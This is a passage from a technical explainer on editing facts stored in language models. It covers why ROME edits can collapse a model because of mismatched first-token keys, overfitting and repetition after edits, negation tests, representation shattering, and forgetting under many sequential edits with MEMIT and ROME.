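The earlier two-dimensional example shows how bad this can get. $W$ was the identity matrix, and $C$ had 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The correct edit made the key $(1, 1)$ return $(1, 3)$, but it also shifted the outputs for the ordinary keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ by 0.4 and 1.6, respectively.

Now let $(1, 1)$ be the averaged key, and suppose that the bare key is $(1, -0.24)$. As before, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\, 1)$. The matrix currently returns the bare key unchanged, so the gap is

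$$v_* - W k_u = (1, 3) - (1, -0.24) = (0,\, 3.24)$$

and the denominator is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 1 \times (-0.24) = 0.01$$

The code therefore adds

$$\Delta_{code} = \frac{1}{0.01}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3.24 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 81 & 324 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the bare key, the second entry of the output moves by $81 - 0.24 \times 324 = 3.24$, and the matrix returns $(1, 3)$ as intended. But the output for $(1, 0)$ moves by 81 and the output for $(0, 1)$ by 324. Over the five ordinary keys in the example, the sum of squared shifts is 131,220, compared with 3.2 for the correct edit. For the averaged key, which stands for the subject in the middle of a text, the matrix now returns $(1, 406)$.

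The result for the bare key would be exact with other numbers too, because multiplying $\Delta_{code}$ by $k_u$ cancels the denominator, however small, and leaves $v_* - Wk_u$. The edited matrix therefore returns the new value on the prompt that editors use to measure edit success, even when it returns absurd values for nearly everything else.

Results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that collapsed models tend to pass the test of edit success. They ran the original code on 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, making each edit to a fresh copy of the model. At the rate Yang and colleagues found, about 19 of these edits should have caused a collapse, but only four failed the test.

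The example also suggests why the text turns into nonsense. A sound edit changes the hidden state only slightly for unrelated tokens, but a tiny denominator makes that change huge for almost every token, and it probably overwhelms whatever else the hidden state contains. In the typical case that Gupta and colleagues show, the model repeats one word endlessly.

### Why the first token matters

Every edit with the released code mixed the two keys, but very few did visible harm. Yang and colleagues found a difference between the harmless and harmful cases when they plotted the keys with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The bare and averaged keys occupied the same region in ordinary cases but formed separate clusters in collapse cases.

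The subject's position explains most of this. In nearly all the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the beginning of the prompt. Its bare key therefore came from the first token of the text, while its prefixed keys came from later tokens. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" is safe because other tokens come before "Needle" even without a prefix.

Two checks suggest that the unusual keys come from the subject's position at the start of the prompt rather than from its wording. In GPT-2 XL, the first tokens of ordinary prompts unrelated to any collapse had keys in the same unusual region. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the prompts that had caused a collapse, the subjects' keys moved back among the normal ones.

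This probably also explains why zsRE edits caused no collapses. The zsRE prompts are questions, which usually start with a word such as "what" or "who", so the subject seldom comes first. Gupta and colleagues found no collapses with zsRE in GPT-2 XL or GPT-J either, but they didn't determine why. They noted that CounterFact's inserted facts are also less probable and its answers are mostly one token long, and that they couldn't separate these effects.

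It is less clear why first tokens have unusual keys. One possible reason is that the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to. Yang and colleagues found no difference between first and later tokens in the encoder of T5-3B, where attention runs in both directions. That fits the explanation, but T5 also differs from GPT-2 XL in other ways, so this comparison alone can't confirm it.

They also tested the position embedding, which encodes a token's place in the input. In GPT-2 XL, giving the first token the embedding of the second position cut the average perplexity after the harmful edits from about 19,900 to 1,400, which still counts as a collapse. The same change made little difference in GPT-J. In the opposite test, they took ordinary cases where the subject was the second token and gave that token the embedding of the first position. Some edits then ruined GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7b, but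 none ruined GPT-J. Position embeddings therefore contribute to the collapse in some models but are not the whole cause.

In GPT-2 XL, different words in first position also end up with almost the same key. At the edited layer, their keys were an average of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. The convergence begins after layer 8, and something similar happens in GPT-J. Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b can collapse in the same way without this convergence, so it can't be necessary for the failure.

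### Llama's start token and the 21 exceptions

The edits that ruin GPT-2 XL and GPT-J normally don't ruin Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, because the tokenizers of these three models put a special start token before every input, so the subject is never in first position. When Yang and colleagues removed the start token and repeated the edits, all three models collapsed. The protection is therefore a side effect of the start token, and the mistake in the code remains.

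Each of 21 edits made Llama2-7b collapse even with its normal input, and the start token doesn't explain why. Their subjects all end in a full stop, as in "Bandai Co., Ltd." or "Joe Garagiola Sr." As in the other models, the denominator is far too small, at 0.01 where 2.63 is normal. Consistent keys prevent the collapse, but nobody has explained why a final full stop makes the bare key so different from the prefixed ones. The same 21 edits left GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b almost unchanged, and Yang and colleagues decided not to investigate the problem further because it was so rare.

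### What the repair costs

Consistent keys stop the collapse, but on the facts that used to cause it, the edit itself then usually fails. The two-dimensional example shows why. The correct change, computed from the averaged key $(1, 1)$, has 0.4 and 1.6 in its second row. For the bare key $(1, -0.24)$, it moves the output by

$$0.4 - 0.24 \times 1.6 = 0.016$$

when a shift of 3.24 was needed. C-ROME has stored the new value under a key that the bare prompt doesn't produce, so the model answers almost as it did before the edit.

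As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose putting a random prefix before the prompt when using the edited model, chosen from the prefixes ROME used to compute the average. The subject then produces a key close to the stored one. The table gives the percentage of collapse cases in which C-ROME's edit succeeded, with and without this prefix.

| Model | Edit success, no prefix | Edit success, prefix | Rewording, no prefix | Rewording, prefix | Rewording, ordinary cases |
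|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2 | 100 | 14.3 | 16.9 | 41.9 |
| GPT-J | 30.6 | 100 | 30.8 | 32.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama2-7b | 18.7 | 91.3 | 12.7 | 29.4 | 46.7 |

The prefix almost completely restores edit success, which is further evidence that the stored fact was intact and only the key was wrong. It helps much less with reworded prompts, where these facts still score well below ordinary ones. It is also awkward to use, because someone has to add irrelevant words to every prompt that begins with an edited subject. The test prefixes came from the set used for editing, so the scores of 100 per cent reflect the most favourable context for the edit.

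Gupta and colleagues made the same correction and called it r-ROME. They also tried the opposite, p-ROME, which uses the bare key throughout. They compared both with the original code on 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, first making each edit in a fresh model and then making all the edits one after another in the same model.

| Edits | Version | Edit success | Rewording | Neighbours | N-gram entropy |
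|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Original code | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 622.0 |
| Separate | r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 621.7 |
| Separate | p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 621.2 |
| In sequence | Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 569.8 |
| In sequence | r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 591.1 |
| In sequence | p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 504.2 |

For separate edits, r-ROME scores about three points higher than ROME on reworded prompts and five points higher on neighbours. Part of this gain may be an artefact of the comparison, because the scores Meng and colleagues reported for GPT-J in 2022 (99.1 and 78.9 per cent) are closer to r-ROME's than to those from this rerun of their code.

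The drop in edit success that Yang and colleagues found is very small here, at 0.18 percentage points, or nine edits in 5,000. That is roughly the number expected if the sample contains about 19 troublesome facts and r-ROME fails on about two thirds of them, as C-ROME did in GPT-J.

p-ROME avoids that failure because it stores the fact under the key that the bare prompt produces. But for a subject in first position, the stored key should then be wrong whenever the name occurs later in a text. In the two-dimensional example, a p-ROME edit moves the output for the averaged key by only about 3 per cent of the shift it gives the bare key. Averaging over prefixes seems the better choice for most purposes, since people mention a subject in the middle of a text far more often than they begin with it.

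The correction matters most when one model is edited many times. With the original code, about one CounterFact edit in 258 ruins GPT-J, so a random series of 1,000 edits has about a 2 per cent chance of containing no such edit. Gupta and colleagues found that such an edit destroys the model wherever it falls in the series. The model then loses the facts inserted earlier, and further edits can't add new ones. They think researchers had missed the problem because few had made many edits to one model and then tested it on ordinary tasks.

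With r-ROME, the change to the weights grew smoothly over the 5,000 edits, and GPT-J didn't suddenly collapse. But its score on neighbouring subjects still fell from 80.6 to 59.5 per cent, and its performance on other tasks also declined. Gupta and colleagues regard this slower damage as a limitation of ROME itself that correcting the code doesn't remove. In 2026, Ren and colleagues found that methods which edit a model's weights still consistently harm its core abilities, so the problem extends beyond ROME.

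## How an edit distorts what the model says about related things

Most single edits leave a model able to write fluently, but it can still give wrong answers to other questions about the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a question about when the tower opened might produce the answer "Paris". Tests of edit success don't detect this damage because they cover only the edited fact, the tower's location.

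### When the new answer is too strong

ROME and MEMIT search for a value that makes the new object almost certain. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that unedited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B recall facts with probabilities of 39, 52 and 49 per cent respectively, while edited facts come much closer to 100. This is overfitting, which means matching a few training examples so closely that results get worse elsewhere. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes overfitting that varies from token to token.

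The value takes effect whatever the question is about, and nothing in ROME's search penalizes "Paris" as an answer to a question about the tower's height. The later layers have to filter out the value when it is irrelevant, which probably gets harder as the value gets stronger.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured how often this goes wrong. They asked edited models questions whose correct answer was not the new object. Suppose an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. They might then ask:

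- which university the founder of Microsoft attended (a multi-step question);
- when Microsoft was founded (same subject);
- who founded Amazon (same relation);
- who founded Amazon, after a sentence stating that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft (new fact stated first).

The table shows the results for GPT-J in per cent. The left half gives the average probability of the new object, here "Steve Jobs". The right half gives the share of questions on which the correct answer was more probable than the new object.

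| Question | New object: unedited | New object: ROME | New object: MEMIT | Correct answer ahead: unedited | Correct answer ahead: ROME | Correct answer ahead: MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | 0.27 | 41.03 | 25.80 | 94.16 | 34.91 | 50.49 |
| Same subject | 0.63 | 54.15 | 33.45 | 80.35 | 6.77 | 17.69 |
| Same relation | 0.31 | 2.51 | 0.95 | 84.28 | 79.64 | 82.14 |
| New fact stated first | 4.60 | 26.13 | 18.30 | 64.81 | 32.57 | 39.32 |

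The damage was greatest on questions about the same subject. After a ROME edit, the new object was more probable than the correct answer on about 93 per cent of them. Answers to questions about other subjects with the same relation hardly changed, because "Amazon" has a different key from "Microsoft". CounterFact's neighbour prompts are of this second kind, so a model can get a good locality score and still answer other questions about the edited subject wrongly.

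Plain fine-tuning caused a different pattern of errors. It raised the new object's probability to 56.46 per cent even on questions about other subjects with the same relation. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because fine-tuning links the new answer to the whole prompt, not just to the subject.

The last row of the table shows that even an unedited model is easily distracted by a name in the preceding sentence, and that editing makes this worse. Editing can also change how a model uses documents about facts that nobody edited. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) reports that in one case, 1,000 sequential edits left a model's MMLU score unchanged but made the model much worse at deciding when to believe a document. Its selective-prediction error, which is high when a model can't tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones,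 rose twentyfold relative to a random change of the same size.

### Repetition and contradiction

Some edited models repeat themselves when a prompt names the edited subject. Park and colleagues found several examples after making 1,000 edits with MEMIT. When they prompted the model with "Louis Bonaparte spoke the language", it wrote "Dutch Dutch language Dutch language" and kept alternating the two words. Their repetition score counts repeated sequences of one to four words, and this output scored 183. If each repeat counts once, a single word written 50 times would score 190, so the output is close to the maximum for its length.

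This is probably because the name "Louis Bonaparte" stays in the text while the model writes, so attention can keep copying from a value that promotes "Dutch". The editor's search rewards the model for giving the new object after the prompt, but not for moving on afterwards.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some loops don't contain the new object. After giving Pervez Musharraf's religion as Buddhism, the model repeated that he had been India's ambassador to China, which scored 130. After placing Hannah Point in Europe, it repeated "The next city is Istanbul, Turkey", which scored 114.

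Such loops were not typical of MEMIT. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average repetition score rose only from 11.1 before editing to 13.1 after 1,000 edits. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, averaged 128.9 on the same model, so most of the model's outputs must have been highly repetitive. But FT-M averaged only 8.5 on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Other outputs are fluent but contradict themselves. One edited model wrote that people in Colombia understand English, then that Spanish is the official language and widely spoken. Another placed Melilla, a Spanish city on the African coast, first in Europe and then "in the northernmost part of Africa". *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dissonance" for a more extreme case, in which the model states the new fact, then explicitly denies it and never returns to it.

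These contradictions suggest that the old fact is still available to the model and can come back when the context favours it. Park and colleagues tried to prevent this with CoRE, a modified version of MEMIT. MEMIT searches for the new value using random text that starts with words such as "The" or "Because" and has little to do with the fact. CoRE instead uses sentences about the subject, the old object and the new object. It also penalizes differences between the hidden states that these sentences produce, so that the edit depends less on any one context.

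In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CoRE's edit success was 55.4 per cent when the preceding sentence named the old object, 9 points higher than MEMIT's. When that sentence contained a related word, CoRE's success was 83.1 per cent, about 10 points higher than MEMIT's. In a separate test, presenting a related sentence as a user's message lowered MEMIT's success by about 13 points, to 73.9 per cent, and CoRE's by about 9 points, to 84.9 per cent.

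CoRE did not reduce repetition. Its average score was 13.3, slightly higher than MEMIT's. So making an edit work in more contexts doesn't necessarily make the text more fluent.

### Attempts to reduce overfitting

Zhang and colleagues report that several common remedies for overfitting work poorly for model editing. Limiting how far fine-tuning can move the weights reduces overfitting, but the overfitting returned when they loosened the limit enough for the edit to work on reworded prompts. Inserting many facts in one batch made little difference, probably because each fact still had only a few examples.

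Adding reworded versions of the new fact made the overfitting worse, probably because they all train the model to give the same answer whenever the subject appears. Adding other facts about the subject worked better. In the Microsoft example, the editor could include the location of the company's headquarters, so that the search has to find a value that also produces an answer other than "Steve Jobs".

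Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses the unedited model as a guide. They put the new fact in its prompt before the question and record how it uses that fact to answer. The search for the new value then minimizes

$$L = a\,L_{subject} + b\,L_{output} + c\,L_{new}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are adjustable weights. $L_{subject}$ keeps the subject's hidden state in a later layer close to that of the guided model, and $L_{output}$ does the same for the probabilities of the next token. $L_{new}$ is the usual term that makes the new object probable. The output term matters most. Without it, LTI did about as badly as plain ROME, perhaps because $L_{new}$ alone still pushes the new object's probability as high as possible.

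In GPT-J, adding LTI to ROME cut the new object's probability on questions about the edited subject from 54.15 to 10.18 per cent. The correct answer's probability rose only from 1.80 to 3.52 per cent, about half of what it was before the edit. Success on reworded prompts fell slightly, from 99.27 to 96.27 per cent.

### Do edits rely on shortcuts?

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that these failures reflect a more basic problem, which they explain by comparing editing with adversarial attacks. In such an attack, a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, through a shortcut that has nothing to do with what the image shows. An editing method also looks for the smallest change that produces a desired output, so it may find a similar shortcut from "Space Needle" to "Paris" without giving the model a usable fact about location.

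To test this, they added the word "not" to the prompt. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After the edit, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" should no longer lead to "English". They also did the reverse, editing the model with "is not English" and prompting it with "is". In a separate test, they asked the model whether "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false.

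They tested nine methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives MEMIT's results on the Llama model, in per cent. The first three columns of figures show how often the model gave the new object, and the last shows how often it judged the new fact to be true.

| Dataset | Edit with "is", prompt with "is" | Edit with "is", prompt with "is not" | Edit with "is not", prompt with "is" | Judged true |
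|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |

On three of the datasets, the model usually gave the new object even after "is not". This fits how these methods work, since the name comes before "not" and so retrieves the same value in both prompts. Only later computation can take the negation into account. Editing with "is not English" fails for a similar reason. The editing method searches for a value that makes "English" probable after those words and stores it under the actress's name, and the formula cannot record that the statement was a denial.

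A negation can stop an edited model from giving the new answer, at least for some kinds of facts. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Wiki-Counterfact, the Llama model gave the new object after "is not" in only 4.2 to 8.2 per cent of cases, depending on the method. These results contradict their claim that all nine methods fail completely on all four datasets.

The negation test also doesn't show how often the unedited model gives the same answer. Before the edit, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English" is a true sentence, and a model might well write it. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models misjudge negated statements even without editing, and that using AlphaEdit to insert negated facts didn't solve the problem. Some of the failures after "is not" may therefore come from the original model.

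The true-or-false test is better evidence that something is missing. A model that answers "English" 98 per cent of the time should label the same claim true more than 65 per cent of the time. The gap was wider in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After MEMIT edits, it gave the new object on 93.4 per cent of the Multi-CounterFact prompts but labelled only 37.3 per cent of the facts true. This test has a weakness too, because "true" is always the right answer, so the score also depends on how readily a model answers "true". There was almost no gap with AlphaEdit on Wiki-Counterfact, where the Llama model scored about 65 per cent on both tests.

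Reducing overfitting didn't solve either problem. Liu and colleagues tested MEMIT with LTI as one of nine methods. On Multi-CounterFact, the Llama model edited this way still gave the new object after "is not" in 66.9 per cent of cases. It classified only 54.4 per cent of the new facts as true, fewer than with plain MEMIT.

The results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. These edits link the new object to the subject's name, and the words that follow the name often have too little influence. But an edit can have effects that a meaningless shortcut wouldn't explain. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL also made up medical details consistent with the new field.

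### What else should an edit change?

An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris obviously also places it in France. It is much less clear whether Seattle should then have a different landmark, or whether the tower was always in Paris or moved there. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the winner of the 1998 award for the most valuable player in American basketball from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. The edit does not specify whether Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, missed that year's finals, or whether Miller played for the Bulls.

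Nishi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hase and colleagues, and another by Hofweber and colleagues, which argue that such questions have no clear answers and that editing is therefore poorly defined. One false statement can fit many different imagined worlds, and the edit doesn't specify which one the model should describe. Correcting a real error is easier in this respect because the editor can check the other facts against the real world, but the editor still has to decide which facts to include in the edit.

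Researchers mostly avoid the difficulty by testing consequences that are hard to dispute. Park and colleagues describe Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits benchmark as testing whether a model updates related facts that the edit has made inconsistent. MQuAKE, which supplied some of the facts in Liu and colleagues' tests, was designed for multi-step questions that depend on several edited facts at once. Nishi and colleagues report that, in Cohen and colleagues' work, edits often affected knowledge beyond the edited fact and left the model's knowledge of the world incoherent.

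Edited models make some use of the new fact on multi-step questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of GPT-J, a ROME edit raised the average probability of the correct new answer from 5.20 to 17.96 per cent and lowered that of the old answer from 12.61 to 3.65 per cent. But the new object itself, which doesn't answer the multi-step question, had a probability of 41.03 per cent. For example, a model edited to name Steve Jobs as Microsoft's founder may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which university Microsoft's founder attended.

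Zhang and colleagues conclude that overfitting suppresses the correct answer, but their figures only partly support this. LTI reduced the new object's probability on these questions to 11.12 per cent, and the correct answer was then more probable than the new object on 69.83 per cent of them, up from 34.91 per cent. However, the correct answer's probability also fell slightly, to 17.17 per cent. Overfitting explains why a particular wrong answer is often more probable than the correct one, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason why the correct one is improbable.

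Part of the problem may be that the search for the new value only tested whether the model could output the name "Steve Jobs". To answer the question about the university, the model also has to use that name to retrieve information about him.

A better value wouldn't help when a prompt reverses the statement or uses another name for the subject, because the edited key doesn't occur in those prompts. An editor would need to store the fact under more keys and know in advance which ones people will use.

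### Representation shattering

Nishi and colleagues invented facts whose connections they knew exactly, so that they would know what each edit should change. They arranged 2,048 entities in a ring and defined eight relations, which name the entities one, two, three and four places away in either direction. If an entity's right-hand neighbor changes, several other answers have to change as well. They made three such rings from the same entities, each in a different random order, which gave 24 relations in total.

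They then trained a small two-layer transformer on random walks through the rings. Each training text alternated between entities and relations, so every consecutive entity, relation and entity stated a fact. For some pairs of opposite relations, they left out of the training data any direct statements in one direction. The model could only infer these by reversing facts it had seen, just as someone who knows that Alice advises Bob can infer that Bob is Alice's advisee.

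The trained model learned the arrangement as a whole as well as the separate facts. It recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts in each ring and did equally well on the reversed ones. It also combined two relations correctly in 79 to 94 per cent of cases. When the researchers plotted the model's internal vectors for the entities in two dimensions, the vectors formed a ring in the correct order.

Even correcting a mistake damaged the model. When Nishi and colleagues used ROME to fix facts the model had learned wrongly, its recall fell by an average of about 22 percentage points on all three rings, including the two that the edit didn't concern. Its accuracy on combined relations fell by about 30 points.

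They also inserted false facts and varied how far the new object was from the old one on the ring. To measure the effect on the model's internal arrangement, they calculated the distance between the vectors of every pair of entities. If $D$ is the table of these distances before the edit and $D_*$ the table afterwards, the distortion is

$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D\|}{\|D\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. $R$ is zero if every distance stays the same.

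The next table shows the average results for a ring whose facts ROME was supposed to preserve. The accuracy figures are changes in percentage points.

| Places between old and new object | Direct recall | Reversed facts | Two relations combined | Distortion $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.91 | −1.83 | −5.32 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.70 | −66.88 | −71.21 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.49 | −75.67 | −78.70 | 25.32 |
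| 4 | −75.42 | −75.67 | −78.87 | 27.28 |

Replacing an object with its immediate neighbour did little harm, but when the replacement was two places away, the model lost most of its accuracy. At greater distances, distortion kept growing while accuracy hardly changed, probably because it was already low. After the worst edits, the vectors no longer formed a ring, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. They found the same link between distance and distortion with other editing methods.

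Among the edits that corrected mistakes, distortion explained about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$). This doesn't prove that the distortion caused the loss, because a large change to the weights could distort the vectors and lower accuracy separately. The experiment that varied the distance is stronger evidence, because the researchers chose how far each edit had to move an entity. They regard it as compelling support for a causal link, but not formal proof.

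A two-layer model trained on invented rings is also very different from one trained on ordinary text, so Nishi and colleagues looked for a ring in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They found one in its vectors for the months of the year. They then used MEMIT to make the model miscalculate dates. For example, the model should complete "January is followed eight months later by the month of" with "September", and an edit could change this to "August", "July" or "June", which are one, two or three months too early. They made 36 edits for each of these three distances, in batches of four.

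The further the edits moved the answer, the more they distorted the ring of months, and the more the model's score fell on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The number of edits was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden drop in the small model. The researchers saw a similar pattern in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

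Most facts don't lie on a ring, and it is hard to say how far Paris is from Seattle in a model's internal space. In preliminary tests, Nishi and colleagues also found shattering among countries and their cities, which form a tree and are more like the Space Needle example.

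## Writing many facts, at once or one after another

Inserting 10,000 facts with ROME takes 10,000 runs, and each run can disturb the facts already stored. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presented MEMIT, which inserts all the facts together. Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not require a matrix to return each new value exactly, and it divides the change among several layers.

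### One computation for all the facts

As before, let the columns of $K$ be the preserved keys and those of $V$ their values. Let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts. In each layer, MEMIT looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that minimizes

$$\|\hat W K - V\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

The left term measures how much the new matrix disturbs ordinary text, and the right term how far its outputs are from the new values. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of the same objective. ROME enforces the new fact as an equality constraint, while MEMIT minimizes a sum of squared errors.

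Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W\,(KK^T + K_1K_1^T) = VK^T + V_1K_1^T$$

Meng and colleagues again assume that the old matrix $W$ is the best fit to the preserved pairs, so $WKK^T = VK^T$. Write $C$ for $KK^T$ and $\Delta$ for $\hat W - W$. Subtracting the equation for the old matrix leaves

$$\Delta\,(C + K_1K_1^T) = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^T$$

and therefore

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^T\,(C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

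Each column of $V_1 - WK_1$ is the difference between the wanted value and the current value for one fact. The inverse includes the new keys as well as the ordinary ones, so the formula also accounts for overlap among the new facts.

The scale of $C$ cancels out of ROME's formula, but it matters here. Meng and colleagues set $C$ to $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary text, usually with $\lambda = 15,000$. This gives ordinary text the weight of 15,000 keys, so a batch of 10,000 facts has about two-thirds of that weight.

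For a single fact with key $k$, the result is ROME's change multiplied by

$$\frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad q = k^T C^{-1} k$$

In the two-dimensional example, where the key $(1, 1)$ should return $(1, 3)$, $q$ is 1.25 and the factor is 0.56. The edited matrix returns $(1, 2.11)$, so the edit makes just over half of the intended change, but the sum of squared shifts over the five ordinary keys falls from 3.2 to about 1. A smaller $\lambda$ would bring the result closer to ROME's.

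### Dividing the change among layers

Causal tracing in GPT-J pointed to MLP layers 3 to 8. Each layer adds to the same running sum, so any of them can supply part of a new fact. Meng and colleagues spread each edit across all six layers to keep the weight changes small, because earlier work had found that smaller changes make a model more robust.

For each fact, MEMIT searches for a vector in the same way as ROME, but its vector $z$ replaces the whole hidden state after layer 8, the last of the edited layers, at the subject's last token. The difference between $z$ and the current hidden state $h^{(L)}$ is what the six layers together have to add. At layer $l$, the editor aims for

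$$\frac{z - h^{(L)}}{L - l + 1}$$

where $L$ is 8. Layer 3 should therefore supply a sixth of the difference. The editor reads the keys that enter layer 3, applies the formula to all the facts, and changes the matrix. This alters the input of every layer above, so the editor runs the model again before computing new keys and a new difference for layer 4, which should supply a fifth of what remains. Layer 8 has to supply everything still missing.

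Each of the six layers usually falls short of its target, because the formula balances fitting the new values against keeping the preserved ones. The later layers then have to make up the shortfall, so the last one probably changes most. If every layer met its target, all six would contribute equally.

### Ten thousand facts in 2022

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J with four methods. MEMIT and the trained editor MEND processed the facts as a batch, fine-tuning optimized a single objective over them, and ROME inserted them one after another. The table also shows MEMIT's results for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. Consistency again measures how closely the vocabulary of the generated text matches that of reference texts.

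| Model and method | Edit success | Rewording | Neighbours | N-gram entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, no edit | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 | 29.3 |
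| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 | 36.9 |

MEMIT inserted almost all the facts and left n-gram entropy nearly unchanged, but it lowered accuracy on neighbouring subjects by about ten points in both models. MEND had almost no effect at this scale, which explains its good scores for neighbours and entropy. Fine-tuning inserted the facts but made the text extremely repetitive.

ROME scored about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, on all three tests that compare the old object with the new one. Its n-gram entropy was only 5 per cent below normal, but its consistency score had fallen almost to zero, so the model was probably writing varied text unrelated to the subject.

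MEMIT succeeded on 96.7 per cent of 10,000 edits with true facts from zsRE, and on 89.7 per cent of the rewordings. Success here means that the new answer is the model's top choice. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 27.0 per cent before editing, 26.6 per cent after MEMIT and 0.9 per cent after ROME.

ROME worked well up to ten edits and began to degrade at 32. For small numbers of facts, it generalized slightly better than MEMIT, and Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's exact constraint. The comparison at 10,000 edits is less fair to ROME because the released code contained the mismatched keys that can ruin a model with a single edit. At the rate Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-J, about 39 of the 10,000 edits would each have been enough to ruin the model.

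MEMIT worked about equally well when a batch mixed different relations, in tests of up to 700 facts. Some relations, such as the sport an athlete plays, were harder than others for every method. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to write the whole batch of 10,000 facts, partly because the code searched for each fact's vector separately.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

MEMIT's formula allows for overlap among the facts in one batch, but like ROME's, it doesn't protect facts from earlier updates. The two-dimensional example shows what can happen. The ROME edit made the key $(1, 1)$ return $(1, 3)$. Suppose a later fact needs the key $(1, -1)$ to return $(1, 0)$. The edited matrix returns $(1, -2.2)$ for this key, and another ROME edit closes the gap. But the key $(1, 1)$ now returns $(1, 1.68)$, so the first edit has lost about two thirds of its effect. A joint computation could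 have stored both facts exactly, with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject edited twice, and inserted each sample into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. Along the way, they checked whether new edits succeeded, how many earlier edits the model had lost, and how well it did on four language tasks: judging sentiment, recognizing paraphrases, drawing inferences and judging grammar.

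They chose CounterFact because edits made with zsRE's questions often failed to carry over into ordinary text. In about 70 per cent of cases, a model that answered the edited question correctly gave a different answer when completing a sentence. After one edit, GPT-2 XL gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's date of birth when asked directly, but continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

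With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell steadily, the model slowly lost earlier facts, and its scores on the language tasks slipped. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, the model abruptly lost nearly all the inserted facts and the ability to do any of the four tasks, and new edits stopped working. Gupta and colleagues call these two phases gradual and catastrophic forgetting.

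Each sudden failure came from a single edit, which also disabled an unedited model. On average, these edits changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal edits did. Gupta and colleagues thought this was a fundamental limit of ROME, but the mismatched keys, discovered later, are a simpler explanation. The gradual decline is therefore better evidence about the effects of repeated editing.

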